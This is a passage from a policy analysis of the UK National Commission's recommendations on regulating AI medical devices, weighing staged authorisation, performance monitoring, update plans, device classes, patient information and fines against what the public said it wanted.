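| New definition and classes of device | Ministers, Parliament, MHRA | New regulations |
| Clearer contracts | Makers, hospitals and surgeries | Guidance or standard terms |
| AI readiness toolbox | Health departments | Guidance and money |
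| Access to redress | Health departments and health bodies | Agreement between them, and new law if liability is to change |
| Telling patients about AI | Health bodies in all four nations | Guidance and money |
| Public search for safety information | MHRA | Money |
| Health equity and human factors | MHRA, makers | Guidance, then regulations for any new duty |
| Fines | Ministers, Parliament, MHRA | Legal powers and money for enforcement |

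### Staged authorisation

At present, the maker of an AI tool that reads scans needs approval before selling it, and afterwards any hospital can buy it. The Commission wants to add a stage between approval and unrestricted sale for new AI models. The MHRA compares this stage to the L-plates that learner drivers display in the UK.

Only some hospitals and surgeries would use a new model at first. Makers could work with providers that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN. MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) records that commissioners were discussing this idea by March. One paper before them proposed accrediting providers with a high level of "AI readiness", so that their patients could have earlier access to AI. Another proposed a pathway for using AI systems at an earlier stage of development.

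These providers would use the model under close supervision and with extra controls. For a tool that looks for strokes, a hospital might have a radiologist read every scan as well, use the tool only on adults, and stop using it if it missed more than an agreed number of strokes. The maker and the hospital would collect evidence of how safe and accurate the tool was on real patients. If the results were good enough, the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation, and presumably more hospitals could use the tool with fewer restrictions.

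Learner drivers take a test with a known pass mark, but the MHRA would have to decide how much evidence is enough for an AI model. That decision is difficult when serious harm is rare. If a tool seriously harms one patient in 2,000 and the first hospitals use it on 1,000 patients, there is about a 60% chance that they will see no serious harm. They would need about 6,000 patients without a case to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below one in 2,000.

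Supervision also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a radiologist catches the tool's mistakes, patients are not harmed and the hospital's results look good, even if the tool is poor. To judge the tool itself, the hospital would have to save its original answer and compare it with the final diagnosis. The best-prepared hospitals are also unlikely to be typical. They may have newer scanners and more specialists, so the MHRA would be wise to ask for results from some ordinary hospitals before it lifts the restrictions.

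The main attraction of staged authorisation is speed. Minutes of the December 2025 meeting of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare record an ambition to make Great Britain the "fastest and safest place" to regulate AI as a medical device, and the MHRA hopes that UK patients will get promising models before anyone else in the world. That will depend on how much evidence makers must provide before the first stage. The new stage will only add work if the MHRA requires as much evidence as it does now. Requiring less will give some patients new tools earlier but expose them to more risk, which supervision is meant to limit.

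Device law has no general learner stage, so the MHRA would probably need new regulations to create one. It could test parts of the idea sooner in a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products and the regulator tests its rules. The Commission wants the MHRA to use sandboxes more, including to develop and test good practice and safe ways to introduce AI.

The MHRA already has a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of the 51 applicants, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The MHRA worked with these developers to learn how the current rules work in practice and where they could change. Staged authorisation would be much more work if even half of the 44 unsuccessful applicants wanted to take part, because the MHRA would also have to supervise the use of their products on patients.

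The Commission also recommended "predictable mechanisms" for companies to talk to regulators early. If a company learns before its trial that the MHRA will want results from older patients, it can recruit them from the start. The MHRA could offer early advice without new law, but would need enough staff to give it.

### Monitoring a tool in use

Makers of medical devices must already check how their products perform after sale. The Commission wants them to report more regularly on how AI devices perform. It also wants clear processes for telling the MHRA when a tool gets worse or a new risk appears, and better sharing of this information.

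Regular reports could reveal a gradual decline that a single hospital would easily miss, but the MHRA would have to say how large a fall makers must report. Suppose a tool normally finds 90% of cancers, and its maker gets results for 200 cancers each quarter. If the maker has to report any fall of three percentage points or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about one in every ten quarters. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but let a real decline continue for longer. The threshold should therefore depend on how many patients the maker has data for and how dangerous a miss is.

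Robinson reports that the Commission wants surveillance of a device to reflect its benefits and the uncertainty about it, as well as its risks. Including uncertainty is sensible because two tools that look for the same cancer may be equally dangerous if they fail, but one may have ten years of results and the other six months. The MHRA could require yearly reports on the older tool and monthly reports on the newer one, relaxing the newer tool's schedule as evidence builds up.

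Monitoring also depends on knowing which software a hospital was using. The Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce ways to identify AI devices in use, including their versions. Suppose two hospitals report that the same product missed strokes, but one runs version 3 and the other version 4. Without the version numbers, the MHRA could not tell whether the latest update caused the problem. Hospitals would have to save the version number with each result, because a record of what is installed today does not show which version analysed a scan last March.

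The Yellow Card scheme relies on a person noticing a problem and reporting it. The Commission wants the MHRA to improve the scheme. Some respondents to the Commission's call for evidence did not know that it covered AI devices. The MHRA could add questions about which version of the software was used and whether the clinician followed the software's advice. This would not need a new law, but staff would need time to answer the questions.

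Even a better reporting form would miss many problems with AI. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, argued in its evidence to the Commission that software harms people indirectly, through misleading results, too much trust, bias or gradual decline. It wanted performance monitoring and analysis of real-world data, because there may be no "smoking gun" for anyone to report. The argument deserves some weight because ABHI's members would have to do much of this monitoring. Yellow Cards are still useful for problems that accuracy figures do not measure, such as a button that doctors often press by mistake.

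The MHRA has started work on monitoring. On 6 October it opened applications for a third phase of the AI Airlock, which will focus on surveillance after sale and managing devices throughout their life, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Companies could use it to find out, for example, which figures hospitals can collect without much extra work.

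### Updates approved in advance

The Commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes to an AI device before the maker makes them. The maker would submit a plan, which regulators often call a predetermined change control plan, with its application for approval. The plan sets out what the maker expects to change, how it will test each change, and what result would be good enough. The maker can then release updates that stay within the plan without asking again, but any other update needs a new review.

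For example, the maker of a stroke tool might plan to retrain it every six months on recent scans. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many strokes as the approved one on a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms and no loss of accuracy in any age group. It could rule out new purposes, so the maker would need a new review before adding tumour detection.

If the plan allows each update to be up to one point less accurate than the version before it, ten updates could make the tool ten points worse without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version that the regulator approved would prevent this. The maker should also avoid reusing the same test scans too often, because the model may improve on those scans without improving on other people's.

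The plan can cover only changes the maker controls. Many new tools rely on a large language model from another company, which may change the model for its own reasons. The tool's maker would need an agreement that lets it keep using the old model until it has tested the new one.

Advance approval mainly helps makers, who would avoid repeated reviews, but patients would also benefit if a repair reached hospitals in a week instead of several months. The MHRA would need to write detailed guidance, and probably obtain new regulations, so that approved bodies and makers knew what a plan allowed. Reviewers would have more to read at the start and less later.

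### Which software counts as a device

The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device, so that makers and buyers can tell when the law covers software. It also wants new rules that sort software into risk classes based on clinical risk and how the product may change during its life. HTN quotes the Commission's concern about the "known limitations" of letting makers declare their own products Class I.

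Some products now in Class I may need more than the maker's own registration before anyone uses them. The MHRA could move them to Class IIa, where an approved body reviews the evidence, or keep them in Class I and add a smaller check, such as making the maker publish its test results. Moving every Class I product to Class IIa would be simple but wasteful, since some Class I software does very little harm when it fails. The Commission asked for a proportionate approach to low-risk devices, which suggests it wanted only some products to move.

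Suppose one app advises people with chest pain whether to go to hospital, and another reminds people to do exercises for a sore knee. If both are in Class I, their makers face much the same checks before sale, although a mistake by the chest pain app could kill someone. Under rules based on clinical risk, an outside reviewer would examine the chest pain app, while the maker of the exercise app could still declare its own compliance.

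The function-based approach that the Commission asked the MHRA to consider would suit products with several functions. A single program might transcribe a consultation, suggest codes for the record and warn about dangerous drug combinations. The MHRA could assess each function separately and apply strict rules only to the drug warnings. If the maker later added a function that suggested diagnoses, the MHRA could review that function without reassessing the whole program.

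Functions inside one program are not always independent, though. If the transcription leaves out one of the patient's medicines, the program may fail to warn about a dangerous combination even though the warning function works correctly. A regulator would have to test the drug warnings with realistic transcripts that include mistakes, so part of the note-taker would also come under review.

A new definition could also bring in AI note-takers that device law does not cover now, but the MHRA could instead make clear that these products are outside the law. It is also uncertain whether a new definition would cover general chatbots. In December 2025, commissioners discussed AI sold directly to consumers. But as long as the definition depends on the maker's intended purpose, a company can keep its chatbot outside it by making no medical claims, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

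Changing the definition or the classes would need new regulations. Ministers can amend the 2002 Regulations through secondary legislation, which is usually quicker than an Act of Parliament but still requires consultation. The MHRA could issue guidance on the existing classes sooner, but guidance can only explain the law and cannot change a product's class under the Regulations.

### Shared responsibility

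Approval shows that a product can work safely, but a hospital also has to use it safely. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, argues that health care organisations should ask whether a system is being used safely "here, by these people, for this purpose". A tool that works well with a specialist on duty may be dangerous in a clinic where nobody can recognise its mistakes.

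The Commission therefore proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which makers, health care providers, professionals and regulators each have their own duties. For an AI tool that reads scans, this would probably work as follows. The maker tests the tool, states its limits and monitors its performance. The hospital checks that the tool suits its patients and scanners, trains staff and keeps someone in charge of it. The radiologist uses it within its limits and reports problems, and the regulator checks the maker's evidence and acts when something goes wrong.

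These duties would also matter for products that device law doesn't cover. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), which discusses lessons from the Airlock, stressed that developers, the organisations using AI and others in the health system share responsibility for safety whatever a product's legal status. This shared responsibility may be the most practical protection for patients whose doctor uses an unregulated note-taker. But a hospital can check only what the supplier lets it see, and the MHRA has much less power over a supplier whose product is not a device.

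The Commission proposed that contracts between makers and health care providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. A maker might promise to warn the hospital two weeks before an update and provide separate results for children. The hospital might promise to use the tool only for the agreed purpose and return data on missed diagnoses. The Commission hoped this would stop frontline staff "carrying the full weight" of responsibility once a tool is in use.

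A large hospital can negotiate such terms, but a surgery with four doctors will often have to accept whatever the company offers. The NHS could publish standard terms for everyone. This would need no new law, and companies would save time by negotiating only once. Patients would still not be parties to the contract, so its terms would not necessarily help a patient who wanted compensation.

#### The AI readiness toolbox

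The Commission wants the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which is responsible for the NHS in England, and the other UK health departments to develop an "AI readiness toolbox". Hospitals and surgeries would use it to judge whether they are ready for a particular product, what risk controls they need and who should oversee them. They would add their own methods to it and in return could look up what others have done.

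The toolbox could prevent a lot of repeated work. If one hospital discovers that an AI scan reader performs badly with an older type of scanner, 50 others should not have to discover the same thing. The toolbox is meant to cover specific products and their continued use, which makes it more helpful than a general checklist but much more work to maintain, because someone would have to revise its advice whenever a product changed and remove advice that no longer applied.

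Providers would assess their own readiness. Hospitals may overrate it, particularly if a high rating gives them early access to new tools, so an outside body should probably check any hospital that wants to take part in staged authorisation. Self-assessment may be enough for ordinary use of an approved product. The health departments could publish the toolbox as guidance, but hospitals would need paid staff time to use it and to fix any problems they found.

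#### Redress for patients

DHSC would also bring together health organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients can get redress, such as compensation or an apology, if their care falls below a reasonable standard. The recommendation does not specify which of these organisations would pay.

The reference to a reasonable standard could leave out some patients who are harmed. A hospital could choose an approved tool carefully and a doctor could use it correctly, yet the tool could still miss a tumour because of a fault that nobody could have known about. The patient would be harmed, but it may be hard to show that anyone provided poor care. The organisations could agree on a single place to complain and a duty to keep the AI's output as evidence, which would help many patients. Guaranteeing compensation in such a case would probably require new law and money for claims.

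### Telling patients and publishing safety information

The Commission proposed what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed" about AI in patients' care. Health organisations in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would agree on a proportionate approach for the whole system, so that what patients are told does not depend on which hospital they visit.

An expectation is weaker than a legal right. A patient who finds out afterwards that the hospital used AI to help with a diagnosis could complain that it had not followed the agreed approach, but could not necessarily take the hospital to court. Informing patients about the use of AI does not mean they can refuse it. Health organisations could introduce the expectation through guidance, but an enforceable right would need a firmer legal basis.

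Telling patients about every use of AI would not help them much. A hospital may use it to filter junk email, plan rotas, sharpen scans and suggest diagnoses, and a patient who received a separate notice about each might not read any of them. Under a proportionate approach, a doctor could mention the diagnostic tool in person and the hospital could list the rota software on its website. The difficult cases are in between, such as the tool that sharpens a scan before the radiologist sees it, which patients may never notice but which could remove a small sign of disease.

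The Commission also wants the public to be able to search for safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents. The MHRA would build on its interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which let people look up reports of suspected side effects for each medicine. Patients would need to know a product's name to search for it, so hospitals would have to name the AI products they use, rather than just say that they use AI to help read scans.

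Incident counts alone could mislead people. A tool with 30 reports from 3 million scans looks worse than one with five from 50,000, but it has one report per 100,000 scans, compared with one per 10,000 for the other. Even these rates would depend on how willing staff were to report problems. The MHRA would need to collect figures on how widely hospitals use each product, and explain that a report does not prove that the AI caused the harm. It would also need money to run the service and keep it up to date.

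The Commission also recommends better warnings to patients and professionals about safety problems, educational material on how regulation works, and more involvement of patients and the public. It wants makers to design devices around their users and give those users clearer information. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the technology working group, said being honest about uncertainty would help clinicians and patients judge when to question an AI system's output. For example, a tool could warn a radiologist that its maker had tested it on very few children.

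### Health equity and human factors

HTN reports that the Commission considers health equity a critical part of a device's safety and performance. On that view, the regulator would treat a skin cancer tool that worked poorly on dark skin as having a safety fault, much like a tool with a high overall error rate.

The MHRA could begin by issuing guidance on which groups makers should test their tools on and how they should report the results. To refuse approval to makers who did not do this, it might need to make the duty explicit in regulations. Hospitals would also have to record characteristics such as ethnicity accurately, or a tool could perform badly for one group for years without it showing in the figures.

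The Commission also recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on taking human factors into account when they develop, design and test AI devices. Human factors are the ways in which a product's design and people's working conditions affect how they use it. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, describes this recommendation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

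Human factors largely determine whether a human check works. ai@cam warns that a person can remain responsible in name for a decision that the AI has already shaped or settled. Suppose a tool sends a doctor 100 alerts a day and only two of them matter. A doctor who has already dismissed 60 false alerts that day may well dismiss a real one too. A maker that tested only the tool's accuracy would still count this as a success, because the tool detected the problem.

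Makers could find such problems by watching staff use a tool during a normal shift, with interruptions and a queue of patients. They might then change the tool to show fewer alerts, or to ask for the radiologist's opinion before revealing the AI's answer. This testing costs more than running the software on stored scans, but a maker can do much of it before sale with a few dozen clinicians. Carrying out the recommendation would require only guidance at first, but a maker in a hurry could easily ignore that guidance unless reviewers asked to see the test results.

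### Enforcement and fines

The Commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including financial penalties for makers that break the law. This matters particularly for self-declared Class I products, because no outside reviewer checks them before sale. ABHI called enforcement against them "especially low-visibility" and warned that, without credible enforcement, regulation no longer keeps competition fair. A company that pays for proper testing can easily lose business to one that skips it.

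A fine would give the MHRA an option between a warning letter and a ban. If the maker of a reliable stroke tool is six months late with its performance report, a fine would put pressure on the company while hospitals keep using the tool. A fine would be much too weak a response to a tool that was missing strokes. The MHRA would need to restrict that tool or stop its use.

The size of the fine also matters. If a company saves £200,000 a year by not monitoring its product and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed £1 million to make breaking the rules unprofitable on average. A small firm could not pay that, and it might barely affect a very large one, so there is a case for linking fines to a company's sales. The MHRA cannot use guidance to give itself the power to fine, so ministers would have to ensure that the law provided it.

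The MHRA would also need enough staff to find companies that break the rules. The government responded to earlier recommendations from the Regulatory Horizons Council in DHSC's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, and accepted only "in principle" that the MHRA should have a long-term funding commitment for regulating AI. DHSC provides most of the money for the agency's work on devices, and fees from companies cover the rest. In October 2023 the NHS AI Lab gave the MHRA £1 million, a small sum compared with the cost of reading regular performance reports, supervising new models in hospitals and running a public database.

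## How the recommendations compare with the public's priorities

The MHRA has claimed twice that the recommendations respond directly to what people asked for. In September it gave two examples, the new expectation to be informed and continuous monitoring. In October it repeated the claim in *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), a set of guides for patients, health professionals, providers and industry, but this time it was referring to the priorities of all four groups together. Patients and companies had disagreed about privacy and about whether the current rules are too loose, so recommendations that respond to all four groups could still disappoint patients.

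Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, went further. She said patients want to know when AI is used, want it to support clinicians rather than replace them, and want clear accountability, and added, "That's exactly what our recommendations deliver." It is much harder to show that the recommendations deliver what patients want than that they respond to it, because the Commission can respond to a request without granting it.

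The Commission addressed nearly everything the public asked for, but often in a weaker form. The table covers AI tools that are medical devices. The recommendations for tools outside device law fall further short of what the public wanted.

| What the public wanted | Closest recommendation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: as good as the relevant clinician with enough time | Real-world evidence during staged authorisation, regular performance reports | Partial: no minimum standard |
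| Human oversight, especially of diagnosis | Close supervision of new models, readiness toolbox, human factors guidance | Partial: no general requirement |
| Proportionate rules | New definition and risk classes | Full |
| Fair treatment: no worse care for any group | Health equity as part of safety and performance | Partial: no limit on gaps between groups |
| Monitoring, with power to step in | Continuous monitoring, performance reports, stronger enforcement | Full |
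| Accountability | Shared responsibility, clearer contracts, access to redress | Partial: unclear who would compensate a patient |
| Being informed | Expectation to be informed, public search for safety information | Partial: not a legal right |
| Choice: a way to opt out | None that the MHRA or HTN describes | Missing |

The two recommendations that fully matched the public's priorities, more monitoring and proportionate rules, were also the easiest to agree on. A majority of every group that answered the call for evidence wanted more monitoring, and proportionate rules can satisfy both patients and companies. The public got less of what it wanted where that would be costly. An opt-out can require a hospital to run a second service, and a high standard for accuracy keeps products off the market.

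Workshop participants took a stronger position on fairness than the Commission did. They set a limit that would rule out some tools, while the Commission treated equity as a critical aspect of a device's safety and performance, which the MHRA could weigh as one consideration among several. The MHRA could therefore follow the Commission's advice and still approve a tool that fails the participants' test.

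### Staged authorisation and the demand for evidence first

In the annual survey, 72% put strong evidence ahead of quick availability, and workshop participants wanted speed only after accuracy and oversight were assured. Staged authorisation, however, would bring models into use while evidence is still incomplete. Patient Safety Learning, a patient safety charity, summarises the official response in *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It says the government will explore letting the NHS use promising tools "earlier under close supervision" while it gathers more real-world evidence.

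Supporters of this route can point to the participants' own standard, that AI should match a clinician in a real-world setting. Showing this requires using the tool in such a setting, so no tool could qualify if the public insisted on complete real-world evidence before any real-world use. *Regulating AI in healthcare*, a BMJ Group article, points out that small controlled trials, where the study protocol fixes staffing levels and record-keeping, do not match conditions in a busy hospital.

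Supervision can also protect patients in the meantime. If a radiologist reads every scan before looking at the AI's result, patients get the human check they would have had anyway, plus a second look. A poor tool then does them little harm beyond some false alarms. At present any hospital can buy a tool as soon as it is approved, so a gradual start could even expose fewer people to a bad one.

In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, Denniston wrote that products should reach patients in as fast and "frictionless" a way as possible, because delay could harm patients and can destroy the small companies that build these tools. Workshop participants cared about waiting lists, so they might well accept that delay could harm patients. The argument about small companies is less likely to persuade the public, since 71% of respondents to the annual survey put strict rules ahead of encouraging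 companies to develop AI in the UK.

The case against begins with the risk that a supervising radiologist will defer to an AI tool when it is wrong. Suppose 100 patients have had a stroke. A radiologist working alone would find 90 of the strokes, a new tool would find 80, and both would miss the same five. If the two read the scans separately and the hospital follows up whatever either finds, it finds 95. But only the radiologist would catch 15 of those strokes, and a radiologist who sees "no stroke" on the screen first may defer to the tool in some of those cases. Deferring in five of the 15 cancels the tool's benefit, and deferring in more than five leaves patients worse off than without AI, even though a specialist supervised every scan.

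Supervisors can check little of what some AI tools do. If AI predicts which patients will fall seriously ill at home next month, a nurse cannot verify the prediction by looking again. A hospital that wants AI because it is short of radiologists may have none to spare for rereading every scan. Close supervision of these tools would mostly mean keeping records and being ready to stop using them, which is much less than the participants meant by oversight.

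Patients in the first hospitals would also take on some risk for the benefit of later patients. The Health Research Authority (2026), which oversees the ethics of health research, asked the Commission to clarify when work with AI counts as research. The distinction matters because researchers usually need ethical approval and the patient's consent, while a hospital that uses an AI tool in ordinary care does not have to offer an opt-out. Staged authorisation is partly care and partly a study, because one of its purposes is to collect evidence. If regulators treat it only as care, patients could help to test a new model without being asked.

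Whether staged authorisation meets the public's condition therefore depends mostly on how much evidence the MHRA requires before a tool is first used on patients. Keeping today's evidence requirements and adding supervision would give the public more than it has now. But if the MHRA accepts less evidence because a clinician will be watching, oversight replaces part of the evidence, and the participants wanted both. Even today's requirements may be too low. In its response to the call for evidence, the Faculty of Public Health, a professional body for public health specialists, strongly disagreed that the current requirements for clinical evidence are sufficient.

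The MHRA could respect the public's order of priorities by starting with a silent stage. The hospital would run the tool on real scans and compare its answers with the final diagnoses, but nobody would see the answers during treatment, so no patient's care would change. The MHRA would then know how accurate the tool was on that hospital's patients, but not how doctors react to it, so supervised use would still have to follow. Patients would wait a few more months for any benefit, but most survey respondents seemed willing to accept that kind of delay.

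### No minimum for accuracy

Accuracy was the participants' highest priority, and they described how good a tool should be. Neither the MHRA's summary of the recommendations nor HTN's includes a comparable minimum for any type of tool. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had reason to consider one, because the summary of its evidence, published before the recommendations, listed "clear standards for safety and effectiveness" among the conditions for using AI.

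Several of the proposals on performance compare a tool with its own earlier results. Makers would tell the MHRA when a tool gets worse, and a plan for updates would probably require each new version to perform at least as well as the approved one. A tool that finds 80% of tumours when it goes on sale and still finds 80% three years later would pass both checks, even if a radiologist with enough time finds 90%. Approved bodies and the MHRA would still decide case by case whether 80% is good enough at the start.

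There are good reasons not to apply one benchmark to all AI. Some AI does a job that no clinician does, such as estimating from a routine heart tracing who is likely to develop heart failure years later. And if AI keeps improving, most tools may soon beat the clinician, so products that are clearly worse than their competitors would still meet the benchmark. A hospital choosing between five tools that all outperform radiologists would want to know which misses the fewest cancers.

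The MHRA could still use the public's standard where it fits. Staged authorisation is an obvious place to do so, because the MHRA will have to decide what a model must achieve before it moves on from close supervision. The regulator could ask the maker to show that the model matches a named type of clinician who has enough time, or to explain why no such comparison is possible. The Commission's wording allows this but does not require it.

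### Human oversight, assumed more than required

Despite Hughes's assurance, neither HTN nor the MHRA describes a recommendation that would stop a company from selling a tool designed to work alone.

The Commission seems to have assumed that a clinician would be present. New models would start under close supervision, the readiness toolbox would help a hospital decide who should oversee a tool, and better testing of human factors would make the checks more likely to work. But the supervision applies to the learner stage, and a model that does well may move beyond that stage. Hospitals would assess their own readiness, and makers could ignore guidance. Tase Oputu, president of the Royal College of Pharmacy, said in the MHRA's press release that the recommendations align closely with principles that include "meaningful human oversight". That is fair, but a hospital can agree with a principle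 and still cut the number of people who do the checks.

Existing law sometimes comes closer to requiring a clinician's involvement, because it takes into account the purpose the maker intends for a tool. If a company has approval for a tool that helps a radiologist read scans, a hospital that lets the tool report on its own is using it outside that purpose. But the company chooses the purpose, and can seek approval for one that involves no radiologist.

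The MHRA regards note-taking software that suggests clinical codes as outside medical device law, partly because it expects a clinician to review the suggestions. But because the software is not classed as a device, the MHRA has no routine way to find out whether that review takes place.

If a law required a clinician to approve every AI output, a tired doctor could easily comply by clicking "accept" without checking the output. Similarly, ai@cam (2026) says that regulation can set requirements for responsibility, but that the habits that develop on wards and in clinics also determine how staff use AI.

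A narrower rule might work better. The MHRA could treat the removal of a human check as a new purpose that always needs a full review, and forbid makers from including it in a plan for pre-approved updates. A tool with exceptional evidence could still eventually work alone, but no hospital would lose the human check through a series of small updates. This would not satisfy the 36% in the King's College London poll who said a professional must always review the decision, but it would come reasonably close to the view of participants in the workshops, who thought oversight mattered most for high-risk uses such as diagnosis.

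### Informing patients without giving them a choice

The Commission recommended that a hospital tell patients it uses AI, but not that it let them refuse it or ask their permission first.

Most people wanted more than this. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* sums up the public's wishes in a heading as "oversight, consent and accountability", but most people in the poll chose to be told in advance and given the chance to opt out. This is weaker than consent because AI would still be used for a patient who never read the notice, whereas consent would require someone to ask the patient first. The participants with a learning disability in the National Voices focus groups did want to be asked, through a consent process they could follow.

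It also matters when patients are told. If they first learn from a discharge letter that AI helped to read a scan, it is too late for them to object or ask a question. The health bodies that work out the details could decide that patients should normally be told beforehand, at least for planned care. That would bring the expectation much closer to what people chose in the poll.

The MHRA also says the recommendations could give patients more opportunity to "have a say in how AI is used in healthcare". This most naturally means a collective say, for instance through consultations. That may lead to better rules in a few years, but it does not help a patient who wants their doctor to switch off an AI note-taker now.

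Omitting an opt-out is easier to defend than it first appears, because some refusals would hurt the people who make them. If a stroke tool saves lives, and people in the lowest socioeconomic group refuse it most often because they trust AI least, a right to refuse could widen the inequalities that the public wants regulators to prevent.

But that argument applies only to tools that improve the care of the patient who refuses. The Commission could have recommended an opt-out for uses such as note-taking, where refusing is safe and causes little disruption, and honest information about the consequences of refusing other uses. It almost certainly knew that people wanted an opt-out, since they raised it in all three focus groups the MHRA commissioned.

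### Uses outside device law

Workshop participants accepted lighter rules for administrative tools, provided robust oversight remained in place for all uses. The Commission was free to consider administrative tools, since the MHRA described the Commission's subject as including accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern AI, as well as devices. But most of the Commission's stricter proposals, including performance reports and fines, concern medical devices, which are what the MHRA has the power to regulate.

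Other laws cover part of the gap. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare noted that AI systems that are not medical devices may fall under data protection or consumer protection law. Data protection law limits how a company may use a recording of a consultation, and consumer law helps protect against misleading advertising. Parliament did not design either law to make companies test how often medical software omits information.

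General chatbots are the hardest case for the Commission's proposal to divide responsibility between makers, health care providers, professionals and regulators. When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, no provider or professional is involved. If the company makes no medical claims, the MHRA will normally have no device to regulate either, so only the maker is left to take responsibility.

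It is less certain that the participants had chatbots in mind. They were discussing AI in health care, and many probably pictured tools that the NHS chooses. But about four in ten adults in the King's poll had used a chatbot for a health purpose, far more than had knowingly encountered AI in a consultation.

### A scan reader, from expectation to rule

Suppose an ambulance brings a man with slurred speech to a hospital that uses AI to look for strokes on brain scans.

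The public would want proof that the tool is as good as a radiologist who has enough time. An approved body already has to examine the maker's evidence before the tool can be sold, and staged authorisation would add results from the first hospitals to use it. The man would therefore benefit from more evidence than he does today, but neither step would necessarily include that comparison.

People would also want a radiologist to check the result. If the hospital is one of the first to use a new tool, close supervision makes a check very likely. Two years later, after fuller authorisation, whether a radiologist checks the result would depend on the tool's approved purpose and the hospital's night staffing. At three in the morning, the check might be done by one tired doctor who can already see the AI's answer.

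The man can't read a notice about AI in his condition, and nobody would want the hospital to delay treatment for one. Someone can tell him or his family afterwards. An opt-out would also be of little use to him, so the Commission's weaker expectation leaves him almost no worse off in an emergency.

If the tool gets worse over the following year, the proposals fit the public's wishes well. The maker would have to watch for the decline and report it, the hospital would know which version it was running, and the MHRA could fine the company or restrict the tool. The man's daughter could look up the product and read about earlier incidents.

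If the tool misses the stroke and the doctor agrees with it, the family should find it easier than now to discover that AI was involved. They would still have to work out whether the maker, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. For this patient, the proposals' greatest weaknesses are accountability and the lack of a minimum standard.

### A note-taker, from expectation to rule

Two months later, the man has recovered enough to see his GP, who uses an AI scribe. He tells the GP that the hospital has stopped one of his old medicines. The scribe leaves this out of the summary, and the GP, who is running late, signs it.

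People are more relaxed about AI that does paperwork, so they would not expect it to go through years of trials. The workshops and the King's poll suggest they would still expect someone to monitor how well it works, GPs to tell patients when they use it, and patients to be able to refuse.

An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises is not a medical device. The proposals for staged authorisation, performance reports, approval of updates, a public search and fines all concern devices, so they would not cover it. HTN quotes the MHRA's advice that users of such products "should carefully consider what information and practices are needed" to use them safely. A large hospital may have a team for this, but in a small surgery the job could fall to a GP with a full clinic.

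The recommendations would still help the man somewhat. The expectation that patients be informed should cover a tool that writes his medical record, so he would probably know that AI wrote the note. The surgery could also ask for better terms in its contract with the supplier. But nobody would have to know how often the tool leaves out a medicine.

That number could matter a great deal. Ten doctors who each see 25 patients a day produce 250 notes. If one note in 500 contained a serious mistake that the doctor missed, the surgery would file one such note every two days. Most would do no harm, because a pharmacist or the patient would spot the mistake or the detail would never matter again, so the surgery could go a long time without noticing a pattern.

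The rules for scribes may change. Patient Safety Learning reports that the MHRA will consult next year on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. If scribes became Class I devices, their makers would take on the monitoring duties that apply to every device but would not need an outside review before sale. This is close to what the workshop participants described, which was light requirements at the start and continued monitoring afterwards. The NHS could get much the same result without new law by buying only scribes whose makers publish error rates for each version.

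The GP could offer an opt-out straight away by asking whether the patient minds the tool being used. For this tool, an opt-out is the easiest of the public's requests to meet, but the Commission left each surgery to decide whether to offer one.

### The Health Foundation's advice to policymakers

Thornton and colleagues conclude that trust, safety and accountability should be central to regulation, and that public support depends on strong safeguards, above all accuracy and human oversight. Four days after the report, the Health Foundation argued in a blog post, *The AI revolution is inherently human* (2026), that AI regulation should be human too. HSJ's article on the same research, *Trust in AI matters more than efficiency to the public*, describes the public as backing flexible, risk-based rules but demanding human accountability and equal treatment for all patients.

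If public support depends on accuracy and oversight rather than general goodwill, removing the human check to speed up adoption could lose ministers many of the people they were counting on. The experiment on human checks in the annual survey supports the Foundation's view.

The recommendations only partly match the public's priorities on accuracy and oversight, which should worry the MHRA more than the missing opt-out. The Foundation treats accuracy and oversight as essential to public support, and none of the workshop principles the MHRA named is about choice. An opt-out may matter a great deal to the people who want one, but there is little evidence that overall support would collapse without it.

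Regulation that is "human" also has to cover the people who introduce and monitor the software. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said in the MHRA's press release that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. This fits the Commission's emphasis on shared responsibility, unsurprisingly, since Dixon was one of the commissioners. Her role also makes the Foundation somewhat less well placed to judge whether the Commission gave the public what it wants than to say what that is.

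### How far the public's preferences should bind the MHRA

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare called the findings of its research and engagement "one component" of its work, which it would consider alongside further analysis and broader policy. It did not promise to do everything the public asked. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, wrote that industry's priorities were "well represented" in the evidence the Commission published.

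The public's views matter most on questions of value, such as how many unnecessary biopsies are worth doing to find one more cancer. Statisticians cannot calculate the answer, and the people who might have the biopsies should have a large say in it. Public opinion is no help in judging whether a study of 300 scans is big enough to show that a tool finds more cancers.

Many preferences mix beliefs about what works with values. Some people want a doctor to check the AI because they think this catches mistakes, and others because they think humans should make decisions about people's health. If research showed that the check made a tool's results worse, it might persuade only the first group to drop the check for that tool. The answers in the King's poll suggest that the second group is not small, so the MHRA should not assume that better evidence will settle the matter.

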